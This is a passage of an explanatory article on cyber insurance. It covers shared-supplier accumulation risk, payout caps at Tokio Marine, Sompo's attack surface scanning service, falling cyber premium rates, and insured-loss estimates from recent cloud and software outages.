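Selling more policies doesn't reduce an insurer's relative risk from a supplier that many clients share. If losses are independent, quadrupling the number of clients halves the standard deviation of the number of claims, as a share of the expected number, from 22% to 11%. If a fifth of the new clients also use the shared cloud company, that ratio stays at about 140%. The insurer therefore has to know which suppliers its clients use.

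A real failure would hurt some clients badly and others hardly at all, so 200 identical losses is an exaggeration. But companies can share a risk without sharing a supplier. If attackers can use AI to search the internet within hours for systems with a newly disclosed flaw, they could spend the same week hitting many companies that run the affected software. Some of the 800 "independent" clients would then have losses at the same time too.

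Insurers have already dealt with smaller cases. In 2025 ransomware hit MUSE, a system that airlines use for check-in, and disrupted airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. William Altman of CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, told S&P Global (2025) that this single vendor's outage had produced "many small-to-mid claims" at dozens of insurers, and that insurers and reinsurers watch this kind of attack closely.

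### Caps and tighter terms

According to Claims Journal, Yoshinari Endo said Tokio Marine may cap payouts or tighten its terms depending on a client's risk. The article gives no amounts, criteria or start date.

A cap works especially well against shared losses. Suppose that the invented insurer pays each client at most 20 million yen for a supplier's failure:

| | No cap | Cap of 20 million yen |
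|---|---|---|
| Expected payout per year | 2.0 billion yen | 1.68 billion yen |
| Payout if the cloud company fails | 21.6 billion yen | 5.6 billion yen |
| Loss that each cloud user bears | 0 | 80 million yen |

The cap reduces the average payout by 16% and the payout in the worst year by 74%. The 200 cloud users bear the difference. Each user's expected claims fall from 2 million yen a year to 400,000, so each should get a much lower premium to make up for losing most of its cover.

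Lower premiums may be making it harder for businesses that depend on outside technology to notice exclusions and sublimits in their policies, according to *Cyber's soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* (Snape, 2026). A sublimit is a lower limit on one kind of loss within a policy.

Terms based on each client's risk do less to limit losses that strike many clients at once if the insurer looks only at the client's own security. An insurer might sensibly lower the limit for a company with an unpatched server until the company fixes it, but 200 companies with excellent security can still depend on one cloud provider, whose failure could affect them all.

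Tokio Marine limits its losses more directly in its small policy for users of NTT's security service, where all clients share one cap on payouts. The cap fixes the most the insurer can lose, but clients can't know how much they would receive, because that depends on how many others claim.

### What Sompo's scan can find

Sompo is also trying to prevent claims. In October, Sompo Japan, its sister company Sompo Risk Management and TrendAI announced a scanning service for policyholders, クラウド Watch reported in *損保ジャパン・SOMPOリスク・TrendAIが連携、損保ジャパンのサイバー保険契約者にASMを提供* (2026). The service, SOMPO Cyber Risk Scan, started on December 1.

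As a form of attack surface management, Sompo Japan scans the internet-facing systems of policyholders that agree to it, and they can check the results on a dashboard at any time, according to FinWave Japan. The dashboard includes advice on fixing problems, and a support desk answers questions. Companies without a policy can get a one-time check, which won't catch flaws that appear later.

A trial of a rival product gives an idea of what such scans turn up. IPA's *ASM 診断および事例集作成業務 実施報告書* (2026) covers 126 smaller firms scanned with MS&AD's Cyber Risk Finder, which the insurance group developed with the US cyber insurer Coalition. Each firm registered an email address, and the tool looked for systems and flaws linked to the domain name in that address. It found 45 kinds of weakness, including these:

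| Weakness | Risk level | Firms affected |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access login page of a FortiGate device open to the internet | Critical | 7 |
| Microsoft web server software past the end of its support | Critical | 1 |
| OpenSSH flaw that can let an attacker run code | High | 7 |
| Web service without encryption | Medium | 112 |
| Expired security certificate | Medium | 26 |
| Missing browser security setting (Content-Security-Policy) | Low | 125 |

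Almost every firm lacked the browser setting, so its absence doesn't help insurers tell risky clients from safe ones. The critical findings are more informative because there were only 25 in total, so at most a fifth of the firms had one. The tool also checked for leaked passwords and signs of malware, and it grades flaws partly by the size of past insurance claims.

A search by domain name may miss a campaign site under a different name and usually misses a supplier's servers. 三村 reported that Sompo Japan's own leak came through a system at Scala Communications that handled inquiries about SMILING ROAD, a service for companies' drivers. A scan of Sompo Japan's domain would probably have given no warning.

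Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance says clients can also use Cyber Risk Finder to check business partners. A check could reveal an exposed login page at a supplier, but it would not show how many customer records the supplier holds or whether it passes them to a subcontractor. Like other outside scans, it would also tend to miss a server that gives data to the wrong users.

Scans could still help insurers measure accumulation. An insurer can often tell from a website's internet address which company hosts it, so it could use its scan results to count how many clients depend on the same host. It would learn little about the host's security, but it would know how many claims to expect if the host failed. Sompo has not announced any plan to do this.

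### Whether scanning reduces claims

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that an insurer's scanning reduced its clients' claims. IPA's trial counted weaknesses and asked all the firms whether they had fixed anything. The second measure is more useful, but a firm that fixes several flaws can still be breached through another.

Scans should help somewhat. Pain and Romanosky note that many incidents still come from preventable weaknesses such as phishing, weak passwords, unpatched software and badly configured systems. A scan can find some of the unpatched software and configuration errors, but it can't tell whether an employee will click on a phishing link.

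A firm also needs someone to act on the scan results. IPA found that smaller firms typically have no security specialist and assign security to an employee with other duties, which limits what they can do. Sompo's support desk may therefore matter as much as the scan.

Only 126 of the 1,248 invited companies joined IPA's trial. Companies that agree to a scan probably care more about security than those that don't, so Sompo could find fewer claims among scanned clients even if the scans had no effect. A fairer test would offer the scan to randomly chosen clients first and compare their claims with those of clients not yet offered it.

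The test would have to be large. If 2% of unscanned clients had a claim each year and scanning reduced that to 1.5%, an insurer would need about 11,000 clients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. If claims are rarer, as the premiums for small firms suggest, it would need more clients. One of Japan's largest insurers might manage a test of this size, especially over several years.

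### Falling prices around the world

Cyber insurance was getting cheaper when the attacks began. Worldwide cyber rates (the price of a given amount of cover) fell 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the 13th straight quarterly decline, according to the insurance broker Marsh, cited in Hemenway (2026), *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*. US rates were flat after a series of declines.

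The quarter ended on September 30, too early for these figures to show much effect from the autumn attacks. No insurer, broker or rating agency appears to have attributed a change in cyber rates to the attacks in Japan or South Korea. Endo discussed payouts and terms, not prices.

Cyber claims have risen while prices have fallen, at least in the United States. US insurers reported more than 56,000 cyber claims in 2025, up 20% in a year, according to Claims Journal. Some of that increase may come from growth in the number of policies. But Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, also reported rising loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) and suggested that US prices might be near their floor.

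Marsh found that insurers were looking more closely at cyber risks involving AI, dependence on vendors, privacy and ransomware, but that buyers of commercial insurance could generally still get lower rates, higher limits and lower deductibles. This competition makes it difficult for one insurer to tighten its terms. A client that dislikes a new cap from Tokio Marine can ask another insurer for a quote, though a client with serious security problems may be offered the same terms everywhere.

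Reinsurance is one reason prices stayed low. Marsh described reinsurance terms as favorable across commercial insurance. If the invented insurer bought reinsurance for everything above 5 billion yen, the reinsurer would pay 16.6 billion yen when the cloud company failed, or an average of about 330 million yen a year. The reinsurer would charge more than that average because it has to keep a large sum ready.

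Reinsurers also have an accumulation problem, because they sell to many insurers whose clients may all use the same cloud company. South Korean insurers rely heavily on foreign reinsurers, so they could face higher costs after a failure that affected none of their own clients.

Public statements from reinsurers and rating agencies have been fairly general. Hughes (2026) reports in *Cyber insurance growth challenged as rates fall and AI evolves* that Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, expected demand to keep growing but warned that sustainable growth would require clearer understanding. Fitch's comments after the South Korean attacks concerned the banks. Neither Swiss Re nor Fitch appears to have published an estimate of what a wave of AI-driven attacks would cost insurers.

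Many reinsurance contracts renew on January 1, and Japanese ones often renew on April 1. Those renewals will be the first good chance to see whether the autumn attacks changed what reinsurers charge.

### What recent shared outages cost

Estimates do exist for large technical failures. Microsoft 365, which many companies use for email, had a long outage from November 12 to 14, 2026. Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) collected three estimates of the insured losses:

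- CyberCube thought they would most likely be under $100 million, with an upper limit of $350 million.
- The rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected $300 million to $500 million.
- The broker Acrisure expected $700 million.

The highest of the three estimates for the outage is more than seven times CyberCube's most likely figure. The estimates differ partly because it is hard to know how many clients have cover that applies. A technical fault during a network upgrade caused the outage, and some cyber policies pay only for attacks. Recamara (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*, also wrote that waiting periods and policy wording would decide who gets paid.

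The severe disruption lasted about 18 hours, longer than the usual waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours. CyberCube still expected modest losses because most businesses can keep selling without email and employees could communicate in other ways.

Earlier outages produced estimates of a similar size. The cloud service AWS failed for up to 12 hours on October 20, 2025, after two automated systems tried to update the same data at once, according to Actuarial Review. CyberCube put insured losses at $38 million to $581 million and expected them to add a low-to-mid single-digit percentage to cyber insurers' loss ratios.

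A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, and CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion. Day (2024), in *Preliminary insured losses from outage between $400mn-$1.5bn*, reported that this was roughly 3% to 10% of the $15 billion in cyber premiums that insurers collected worldwide.

All three were accidents, and the companies responsible wanted to restore service as quickly as possible, whereas an attacker would want to prolong the outage. Under a policy that pays only for the hours after a 12-hour waiting period, the insurer pays for six hours of an 18-hour outage and 228 hours of a ten-day outage. The longer outage lasts about 13 times as long, but the insurer pays for 38 times as many hours. An attack could also destroy or leak data, and none of CyberCube's reasons for expecting a small Microsoft loss account for that.

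### Whether premiums cover the shared risk

Optimists see cyber insurance as a growing business with losses that insurers can handle. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) described the commercial market as strong and growing, with smaller businesses lagging behind. Tokio Marine expects a profit despite the rise in October claims. Claims Journal reported that CyberCube called the AWS outage the type of event that insurers had "modeled, priced for, and underwritten".

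CyberCube said the CrowdStrike outage did not come close to the catastrophe that leading insurers hold capital against, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). Insurers therefore think a much larger loss is possible, and no real event has tested the capital they hold for it.

Pessimists think insurers charge too little for the larger loss that occurs when many clients are hit at once. Prices have fallen for more than three years while companies have become more dependent on a few providers. Marsh Re, a reinsurance broker, expected the Microsoft outage to have little effect but still thought it highlighted the accumulation risk of relying on a dominant provider.

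AI companies are becoming shared suppliers too. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL named an outage at a critical AI provider as one of four AI loss scenarios. The policies that would pay may not mention AI. Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, read insurers' filings with US regulators and found that most of the market had not declared a position on AI losses, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). An insurer could then owe money for a shared failure that it did not consider when it set its prices.

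The recent record supports the optimists about outages of a day or two. It is much weaker evidence about a long attack on a major provider, because an insurer that undercharges for a one-in-50-year failure would usually still show good profits for a decade. Insurers could make the pessimists' case easier to check by publishing how many of their clients depend on each of the largest providers, and how much they would owe if one of those providers stopped working for ten days.
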